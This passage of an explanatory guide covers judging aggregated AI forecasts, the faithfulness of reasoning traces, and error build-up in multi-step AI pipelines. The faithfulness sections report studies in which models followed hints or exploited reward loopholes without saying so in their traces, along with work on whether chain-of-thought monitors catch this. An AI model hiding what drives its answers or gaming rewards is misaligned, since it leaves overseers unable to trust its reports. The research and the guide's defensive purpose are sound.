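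Roger Cooke's method, set out in 1991, gives each expert a track record by including test questions whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. Researchers have used it for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions, where events are too rare for ordinary track records. For every quantity, including those in the test questions, each expert gives three figures: those they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.

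With 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest figure. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, which score 0.00014.

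The method multiplies this calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't gain influence by giving uselessly wide ones. It excludes experts whose calibration score is below a chosen threshold and averages the remaining forecasts, weighting each by its expert's product. The widths of experts' ranges usually differ by a small factor, but the calibration scores here differ by a factor of more than 4,000, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence.

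In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies, using most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. The method beat equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by narrowness, but equal weights did better on calibration alone. The method also depends on test questions that resemble the real one. For the pump maker, good test questions would be about the delivery dates of earlier medical software, not general knowledge of encryption.

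### The surprisingly popular answer

All of these rules struggle when most people are wrong and a few know better, because nothing in the forecasts identifies the few. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) address this by asking people for both an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

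Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this also expect to be outnumbered. Suppose that 60 per cent of people say yes when the true answer is no, and that 90 per cent would say yes if the true answer were yes. People who know these percentages, but not which case they are in, will predict that between 60 and 90 per cent will say yes. Only 60 per cent do, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and the rule picks "no".

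Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48 per cent fewer errors on state capitals but only 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split in the votes.

Future events are harder because there may be no informed minority. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule on sport and American elections, and compared it with statistical models from the website FiveThirtyEight. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

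| Events and forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, most knowledgeable students | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, most knowledgeable participants | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

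The rule seems to help slightly among people who know the subject, but its largest gain over the majority was three or four races out of 110, which could easily be chance. It also picks an answer rather than giving a probability, and it works only for polls that asked the second question. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the idea to LLMs by using the correlations between different models' answers, because the traditional versions can fail when the models are varied.

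### Crowds of AI forecasters

Companies that sell AI forecasts often combine several models. Rules that work for combining people's forecasts can do badly with models. Douven asked 15 LLMs, without letting them search, about events from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Of these questions, 94 resolved after every model's training cutoff. Two of the rules in the table use weights fitted to 160 earlier questions.

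| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Weights learned by a neural network | 0.264 |
| Weights learned by logistic regression | 0.241 |

Log-odds pooling did even worse than the median, whereas on Metaculus it did better. The models' forecasts were far too confident given how little information they contained, so the rules that preserved more of that confidence scored worse, and extremising would have scored worse still.

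Douven attributes the success of the learned weights to differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy. The weights may have succeeded just as much because they kept forecasts close to 50 per cent. Douven also found a simple formula, based on subtracting one model's forecast from another's, that scored 0.243. This formula can only give probabilities between 27 and 73 per cent, and a forecaster who always says 50 already scores 0.25. The logistic regression did learn more than caution, since given one event that happened and one that didn't, it rated the first more likely 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the average.

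*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains in data from ForecastBench. The researchers sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions, then tested whether two weaker models could together match the strongest in their group. With learned weights, at least one pair did so in 11 of the 16 groups. Using five models instead of two brought little further improvement.

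This result depends on hindsight, because Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from the same scores they were reporting. The groups had 70 eligible pairs on average, and the larger ones had well over 100. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28 per cent matched the strongest model when combined with learned weights and 6 per cent when combined with a plain average, so a randomly chosen pair would usually have done worse than the best model. In the main experiment, the researchers also split the questions into training and test halves at random, not by date, so parts of one question could appear in both halves. A more dependable finding is that the learned combination beat both of its members in 96 per cent of pairs, compared with 66 per cent for the plain average.

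The best model to combine with a strong one may not be the next strongest. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a company that builds AI forecasters, tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, on 113 questions from Metaculus. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate alone, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and give no confidence intervals, so the order of the models could change with another set of questions.

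The similarity between models' errors is harder to measure than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones.

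But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Suppose two people toss separate coins to choose between saying 40 and 60 per cent, on events that happen half the time. The variance of each error is 0.01 from the coin plus 0.25 from the shared outcome, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though their forecasts are independent. The 0.77 therefore reflects both shared habits and unpredictable outcomes, and the comparison with people is fair only if the human figures use the same definition. Unpredictable outcomes are not the whole explanation, since the Metaculus community scored 0.084 on these questions and the best of the three models scored 0.161. Much of the models' error was avoidable, but averaging three models that all missed the same evidence would not have recovered that evidence.

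Combining a good forecaster's predictions with worse ones can also reduce accuracy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models and people rank 30 projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, then compared the rankings with the amounts the projects finally raised.

| Ranking | Correlation with the final ranking |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
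| Best person (a trained investor) | 0.45 |
| Best model and best person | 0.67 |
| Best model and GPT-5 Mini (0.71 alone) | 0.77 |

The gain in the last row was not statistically significant. Combining the top three models, all 20 models, or every model and person gave results below 0.74. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that, for this task, choosing the best model is better than simple averaging or voting.

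This advice assumes that the user knows which model is best. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' order correlated at only 0.54 with their order in the first test. Which ranking is best can also depend on its use. The pooled judgements of 346 managers had a correlation of just 0.19, but their five favourite projects raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's five. The case for averaging is stronger for an officer who has no track records than for one who knows that one forecaster is far ahead.

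### What to ask about a published aggregate

Suppose the forecasting company gives the officer a single figure of 80 per cent for the pump maker. The officer should first ask how many forecasts it combines, and whether they come from different forecasters or repeated runs of one model. Averaging ten runs of the same model mostly removes its random variation but leaves its systematic errors.

The officer should also check how far apart the forecasts were. An average of 80 could come from 78, 80 and 82 or from 60, 85 and 95. In a comment on Sevilla's post, Neyman suspects close agreement is a reason to extremise less, because it suggests the forecasters know the same things. Wide disagreement does not justify extremising either, especially when some forecasts are above the base rate and others below it.

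The right way to combine forecasts depends heavily on what the forecasters saw before answering. Suppose a prediction market stood at 70 per cent, and three forecasters who had seen it each said 80. If each moved up because of separate evidence, each one's evidence raised the odds from 2.33 to 4, a factor of 1.71. Multiplying the market's odds by that factor three times gives 11.8, or 92 per cent. Treating the forecasters as having started from 50 would count the market's information three times and give 98 per cent. If two of them had copied the third, the answer would be 80. ForecastBench entrants were shown the market price on market questions, so their agreement on those questions partly reflects that price.

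The officer needs to know which rule the company used, to avoid correcting the figure twice. If the company has already extremised by a factor of 1.73 and the officer does so again, the total factor is about 3. For three forecasters, that means assuming their evidence does not overlap at all.

If the company will not answer, the officer can still work out whether the answers would matter. Suppose the hospital would wait for the pump maker's update at any probability above 75 per cent. Then it would wait at either 80 or 99 per cent, provided the forecasters are not overconfident. If it would wait only above 95 per cent, the decision depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, so the officer should ask them what they know before relying on the pooled figure.

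## Weighing the explanation that comes with a result

One of the three forecasters explains the figure of 90 per cent for the pump maker by saying that the software is finished and that the regulator usually approves such updates within nine months. The officer can treat this as an argument and check it by asking the maker whether the software is finished and looking up how long earlier approvals took. The officer can also treat it as testimony about how the forecaster reached 90 per cent, and ask whether the forecaster really reasoned this way or settled on 90 by feel and found the reasons later.

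An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still contain a sound argument. For example, a model might copy the answer "the pumps can run the new encryption" from a web forum and then write out a correct calculation of the chip's speed. The calculation supports the answer as well as it would if the model had used it to reach the answer. Conversely, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect.

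Faithfulness matters most for the parts of an explanation that the officer cannot check. "I found no sign of delays" is useful only if the forecaster looked for them. A faithful explanation also helps the officer predict what the forecaster will do next, because a forecaster who really relies on the regulator's timetable should change the forecast when the timetable changes.

### Reasons people give afterwards

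In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen based on the knit or the workmanship. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. When they asked for reasons, they sometimes secretly handed over the rejected photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, in some cases by citing a detail that only the rejected face had.

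These choices show that people can sincerely give false reasons. But they were trivial choices between similar options, so we can't infer from them how often experts give false reasons for important judgments.

Asking for reasons can also change the judgment. In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote down their reasons before rating them. Those students probably gave too much weight to whatever was easy to put into words.

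Something similar could happen to experts who rely on intuition. A nurse who has seen thousands of patients may recognise that one is getting worse without being able to say how. If the hospital demands a reason, the nurse may offer the best one available, although it did not produce the judgment. A doctor who refutes that reason may dismiss a correct warning. Over time, the nurse may also learn to raise only the concerns that are easy to defend. It would be better for the nurse to admit that the judgment is a hunch and say how often such hunches have been right.

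There is also a good case for requiring reasons, because without them nobody can discover that an expert relied on an outdated notice, or that three forecasters all read the same press release. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only where events follow regular patterns and people have been able to learn them from feedback. Nurses often get that feedback within hours, but someone who forecasts the delivery of medical software may wait years for it.

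In 1980, Asher Koriat and colleagues found that people became less overconfident when they listed reasons against their chosen answer, but not when they listed reasons for it. So the officer should also ask forecasters for the evidence against their figures. If a forecaster has a long scored record on similar questions, the officer can rely on the number even when the reasons are thin. Otherwise, the officer has to judge the number mostly by the reasons.

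### Inserting a hint

A model's reasoning trace looks like a record of its work, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers that used such traces and found that 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model. Researchers can test whether a model's explanation matches its reasoning more directly than they can with a person's, because they can run the same question many times with small changes.

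In the hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Anthropic also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score. The models learned to exploit the loophole, but their traces almost never mentioned it.

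*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its figure from the year before.

Much of that difference may come from how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for telltale phrases and counted 74.4 per cent of the traces as faithful. The second added a panel of three LLMs to review the traces that the search had missed, which raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. The third, Claude Sonnet 4 judging alone, counted 69.7 per cent. The table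 compares the last two classifiers.

| What the hint was | Search plus LLM panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| An answer obtained improperly | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| An answer in the grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The classifiers measured different things. The search looked for a mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace may mention the professor's opinion and then derive the same answer as if independently. For the professor hint, 883 traces passed the panel but not Sonnet, and only two passed Sonnet but not the panel. The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel, at 98.9 per cent, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3 per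 cent. A seller's faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the seller says what the classifier counted.

Most users see only the final answer and perhaps a summary of the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long trace than in a short answer. Even so, the explanation in a final answer seems to be much weaker evidence of what influenced the model than the trace is.

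Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the hint. That chance was close to 90 per cent for the small model Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint. Extra traces hardly raised the chance when the hint was in metadata or was a pattern of black squares marking the right answers.

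The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring for someone who reads only one trace. If each trace had a 13.4 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, there would be a 90 per cent chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it (1 − 0.866¹⁶). Zaman and Srivastava's distinction is still useful, because what an incomplete trace contains may be accurate.

### Editing the trace

Another test is to change a step in the trace and check whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model has to find the neighbour of Dax's teacher, and its trace identifies the teacher as Wug. A researcher replaces "Wug" with "Fep" and lets the model continue. If it then names Fep's neighbour, the answer depended on that step.

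Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used puzzles like this with two to six steps. For the small model Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2 per cent of the time. A stricter test, which left the text alone and changed the model's internal activity at the words in question, produced it 76.9 per cent of the time. The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at 20 percentage points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. But part of the gap may come from the internal method, which produced the predicted answer only 83 per cent of the time even when they applied it to the original fact in the question.

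They tested only runs in which the model had answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this can inflate the result. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly. Its answer responds properly to an edit in 72 of those 80 cases, but in only 8 of the other 20. The rate is 80 per cent overall and 90 per cent among the correct answers. In general,

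inflation = covariance of responding properly and being correct / share of answers that are correct

Here the covariance is 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.08. Dividing that by 0.8 gives 0.10, the difference of 10 points. Pan and Pan measured a difference of 7.4 points for GLM-5.3 on arithmetic problems. The difference matters to readers because wrong answers most need catching.

An edited trace could also mislead researchers if the model noticed the edit and behaved differently. This may not be a large problem, since *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models had only a slight ability to detect such edits.

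An answer that stays the same after a step is removed is harder to interpret, because a model that understands the problem may work out the missing step again. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares several tests with human annotators' labels. Given one trace that the annotators considered faithful and one they considered unfaithful, a test based on removing steps picked the right one only 35 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. An LLM judge that read the traces picked correctly 78 per cent of the time. Its success rate was 83 per cent for traces with correct answers and 68 per cent for those with wrong ones.

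The annotators could not observe the model's computation either, so their labels are informed opinions. The LLM judge may have done well partly because it read the traces much as they did.

### Tasks that need written steps

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that traces can be highly informative even when they fail a hint test and are unfaithful in that sense. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) reports that when a model needed written steps to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that it was using the clue. A model can follow a clue such as "the answer is A" without writing anything about it, but if using the clue takes a long calculation that the model cannot do internally, some of the calculation has to appear in the text.

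In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested this idea on 11 models. One of the harder hints gives the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4. Counting A as 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to C. With simple hints, models silently gave the hinted answer 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they did without a hint, and GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With hints that needed calculation, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that used the hints generally wrote out the calculation. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable or unwilling to decode the harder hints, so the result does not show that they are disposed to be open.

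In the Anthropic study of 2025, models mentioned hints in their traces less often on harder questions. This seems to be evidence to the contrary, but the hints were easy to use however hard the question was, and the relevant difficulty is that of the step a model might leave out.

Internal measurements suggest a similar difference between easy and hard tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the program could often do this near the start of the trace, long before an LLM that read only the text could. Stopping the models once the program predicted an answer with high confidence cut the text by up to 80 per cent, with similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it cut the text by 30 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's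 text kept pace with its internal activity on these harder questions, but GPT-OSS's text still lagged somewhat.

Which problems are hard depends on the model. Dhoot found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing anything down, while most of the other models tested could not. The officer can measure this by asking a model the same kind of question with and without written steps. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time with written steps and 30 per cent without, it needs the steps. If it scores 95 per cent either way, the steps may have little to do with the answer.

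A developer can also build a system whose answer has to depend on its written steps. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that most of a model's reasoning takes place in its internal states, but makes an exception for such systems. For example, a model might write a formula that an ordinary program evaluates. Checking the formula and its inputs then amounts to checking how the system got its answer.

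### Finding the steps that mattered

Even when a trace as a whole affects the answer, it can be hard to tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each point in a trace and measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first remark didn't affect the chance of reaching the same answer, but the second, which led the model to get the sign of a coordinate wrong, raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

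For the smallest model, only 1.8 per cent of steps made a clear difference. Du and colleagues asked LLM judges to identify these steps from the text. The best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the measurements allowed. Models trained for the task did better on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where 55 to 60 per cent of their most confident picks were right, compared with 8 to 16 per cent on traces that ended in a correct answer. The study did not test human readers.

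A step can have no importance in this sense and still be essential to the argument. If a model would write "7 × 8 = 56" on every attempt, writing it does not change the chance of reaching the answer, but the answer would be wrong if the product were 54. To judge whether an argument is sound, a reader should therefore look for the steps its conclusion logically needs, which doesn't require knowing which steps influenced the model.

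### Whether explanations help readers

Explanations can persuade people without informing them. In an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, experimenters asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the experimenters had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When they added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent agreed. When they had twenty pages, the empty reason had no effect, so people seem to examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake.

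*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested AI explanations on people who could not check the answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only a "dual explanation", which argues both for and against an answer, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had found that ordinary explanations similarly increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

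*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust another party, with and without an LLM's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent.

The findings can both be true. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and readers accept 60 per cent of them, right and wrong alike. They make the correct decision 56 times, by accepting 48 right answers and rejecting 8 wrong ones. If explanations persuade them to accept 90 per cent, again right and wrong alike, they make the correct decision 74 times, but they also accept 18 wrong answers instead of 12. Their accuracy improves only because the AI is usually right. To show whether explanations improve readers' judgment, an experiment has to report separately how often readers accept right answers and how often they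 accept wrong ones.

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

### Using an explanation

Suppose the hospital's pipeline concludes that the infusion pumps can run the new encryption. According to its explanation, the chip can check 40 signatures a second, the pump needs 5, and no other hospital has reported a problem. The officer can deal with this in five steps:

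1. List the claims that the conclusion needs. Here these are the chip's speed, the pump's requirement and the absence of other obstacles, such as too little memory.
2. Check the claims that have a source or can be recalculated. If the manual confirms both speeds, they count in favour of the conclusion however the pipeline arrived at it.
3. Treat the rest as testimony. The officer cannot verify that no hospital has reported a problem, so the claim is worth only as much as the pipeline's record of finding such reports.
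4. Ask for the best case against the conclusion, and check that too. If the pipeline can argue equally well that the pumps cannot run the encryption, its original argument adds little beyond the facts the officer has confirmed.
5. Give no credit for fluency or length. In the Anthropic study, traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

The multiplier for a judge's verdict also applies to an explanation. If the officer would find the explanation convincing for 95 per cent of right conclusions and 90 per cent of wrong ones, being convinced multiplies the odds that the conclusion is right by 0.95/0.90, or less than 1.1. If the two speeds would pass a check against the manual for 95 per cent of right conclusions but only 20 per cent of wrong ones, a pass multiplies those odds by 4.75.

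## Judging the output of a pipeline with many steps

The pipeline gave the security officer one explanation, but several models had worked on the answer in turn. Each model after the first used the previous model's output without checking it, so an early mistake could pass through every later step and reach the officer stated as fact.

### One report, five stages

The officer had asked whether the hospital's infusion pumps can run the new encryption. The table shows that question at each of five stages and lists the most typical error of each stage.

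| Stage | Typical error | In the pump report |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Omission | The model discards the manufacturer's correction notice |
| Extraction | Misreading | The manual lists two chips, and the model copies the speed of the one that the hospital's pumps don't have |
| Analysis | Unsupported conclusion | The model assumes that the chip can spend all its time on encryption, though it also controls the motor |
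| Checking | False pass | The checker finds the same speed in the manual and approves it |
| Summary | Lost qualification | "Probably, after a firmware update" becomes "yes" |

The officer can find the misreading by checking the manual, and the unsupported conclusion by following the argument. But the officer needs the discarded pages to find the omission, and the longer draft to find the lost qualification.

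Citation errors are the easiest of these to measure. In 2025, Mingxuan Du and colleagues gave several commercial research agents 100 difficult tasks and had an LLM check whether each cited page supported the statement citing it. The page supported the statement for 78 per cent of OpenAI's citations, 81 per cent of Google's and 90 per cent of Perplexity's. In the same year, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found support rates between 40 and 80 per cent for a range of AI search engines and research agents. Those systems are now old, and current ones are probably better.

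Even if 90 per cent of cited claims are supported by the pages they cite, that rate is low for a conclusion that needs 12 of them, since all 12 would have support only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). The conclusion could still be right, because a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

### How errors build up

Suppose an answer needs 20 steps, each step is right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. All 20 steps are then right about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). For that to reach 95 per cent, each step would have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

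This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If the same 2 per cent of questions cause every step to fail, all 20 steps are right in 98 per cent of reports. If no report contains more than one error, 20 × 2 = 40 per cent of reports contain one, and only 60 per cent are sound. From the step accuracies alone, we can therefore conclude only that between 60 and 98 per cent of reports are sound.

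The calculation also assumes that nothing repairs an error once it has happened. In practice, a model that gets an absurd result may go back and find the misread number, and a program that crashes gives a clear sign that something is wrong. Suppose that each step has a 2 per cent chance of putting a correct analysis on the wrong track, and a 10 per cent chance of putting a wrong one right. Then after each step

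new share right = 0.98 × old share right + 0.10 × old share wrong

| Steps | Right without repair | Right with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 85% |
| 100 | 13% | 83% |

With repair, the share levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83 per cent, however many steps follow, so a long pipeline is not necessarily a bad one. But repair requires a later step to be given evidence that conflicts with the error, and a model that only shortens the text will never receive the correction notice.

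The supplier can measure how often later stages correct errors by inserting errors after the extraction stage and counting how many reach the final paragraph. Better still, it can run the whole pipeline on questions with known answers to measure the overall error rate directly. Multiplying step accuracies is mainly useful when nobody has run that test, or for seeing which stage most needs improvement.

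### What a checker adds

If a checker catches 80 per cent of the errors at each step and the drafting model corrects every error caught, the error rate falls from 2 to 0.4 per cent (0.02 × 0.2). The chance that all 20 steps are right then rises from 67 to 92 per cent (0.996²⁰).

| Share of errors caught | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 40% | 79% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 95% | 98% |

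The supplier may have measured the 80 per cent on errors that its staff planted. The drafting model's own errors can be harder for the checker to find, especially if the two models are similar and tend to make the same mistakes. If the checker always misses half of those errors and catches 80 per cent of the rest, it catches only 40 per cent overall, and the chance of a sound report is 79 per cent.

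Running the same checker again would help very little. Out of 400 errors, the first check would leave 240, including 200 that this checker always misses. A second pass could catch about 32 more. A different checker that caught 80 per cent of the 240 would catch 192.

Checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose the checker wrongly objects to 10 per cent of correct steps, and the drafting model introduces an error into one in ten of those when it revises them. This adds almost 1 percentage point to each step's error rate, and the chance of a sound report falls from 92 to 76 per cent. The officer should therefore ask how often the checker misses errors and how often it objects to correct steps, as with any other judge.

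### Choosing the best of many attempts

Many pipelines write several drafts and return the one that a judge scores highest. This usually gives a better draft, but it also makes the winner look better than it is, because selection favours drafts that the judge overrated as well as drafts that are good.

Suppose the drafts' true quality averages 70 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 5. Half the variance in the scores is then error, so on average half of the winner's lead over 70 comes from the judge's errors. The last column assumes that one draft in 100, of average quality, contains something that leads the judge to give it full marks, such as an impressive but invented source.

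| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality if one draft in 100 fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 80.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| 100 | 87.7 | 78.9 | 73.2 |
| 1,000 | 92.9 | 81.5 | 70.0 |

With ordinary errors, more drafts improve the result, though the score rises twice as fast as the quality. With the rare flaw, choosing from 100 drafts gives a worse result than choosing from ten, and with 1,000 the winner has almost certainly fooled the judge. The officer can avoid an inflated score by having a different judge rescore the winner, as long as the same things don't fool that judge.

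Another design keeps writing new drafts until enough checkers approve one. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, give the share of approved outputs that are bad:

failure rate = b × p₁ / (b × p₁ + (1 − b) × p₂)

Here b is the share of drafts that are bad, p₁ is the chance that the checkers approve a bad draft, and p₂ is the chance that they approve a good one. This is Bayes' rule again. If every draft is bad (b = 1), the pipeline will keep producing drafts until the checkers approve a bad one, which it then returns.

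In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, solved a maths problem and then read a scripted reply insisting on a wrong answer. It gave in or made some other mistake 62 times out of 100. A single checker approved 20.6 per cent of the wrong answers and 72.9 per cent of the right ones. If at least three of six checkers have to approve, p₁ is 0.106 and p₂ is 0.950, and the formula gives a failure rate of about 15 per cent. The measured rate was 15.6 per cent, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. (The paper says that four approvals were necessary, but its predictions fit its own formula only with three.)

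In the other experiment, a chatbot had to keep a password secret. It leaked the password in 22 per cent of unchecked replies and 3.2 per cent of approved ones. The formula had predicted 2.2 per cent for approved replies. This was too low because the formula treats all bad outputs as equally easy to catch, but some get past the checkers much more often, and those are the ones that end up among the approved outputs. A version that gave each sampled output its own approval rate predicted 4.2 per cent.

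Watts and Sokol calculate that with enough checkers the failure rate could fall to one in a trillion. They acknowledge that this assumes the output with the highest approval rate is a good one, which nobody can guarantee. If one in 100 draft maths answers were wrong in a way that every checker missed, the failure rate could never fall below 0.01/(0.01 + 0.38), or 2.6 per cent. A sample of 100 drafts would contain no such answer 37 per cent of the time, so the test could easily fail to reveal the problem.

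### Records to ask for

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that people should trust AI agents that gather and produce knowledge only if the agents are demonstrably competent and others can test their claims, with technical records of where information came from. They work for Google, which sells such agents, and the paper is a proposal rather than a test. But the officer can turn the last part into a request. For the pump report, the supplier should provide:

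- the sources, including the 48 pages that the first model discarded;
- the intermediate results, such as the extracted facts with the passages they came from, the calculations, and the checker's objections with the drafter's responses;
- the failed attempts, meaning how many times the pipeline ran, what the other runs concluded, and how the supplier chose between them;
- the human interventions, including who wrote the instructions, who changed anything along the way, and what they already knew.

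The failed attempts are probably the easiest to overlook. If four of the pipeline's five runs concluded that the pumps cannot run the encryption, and the judge preferred the fifth, an officer who sees only the fifth will be badly misled. The officer can also use the number of runs to decide how much to discount the winning run's score.

A supplier may have good reasons for refusing to share its records, such as protecting its methods or other customers' data. It could still let an auditor read them, or show the officer the complete file for one report that the officer picks after delivery. If it will do neither, the officer should judge the pipeline only by its results on questions with known answers, and should not treat the supplier's description of its checks as evidence that they work.

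### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

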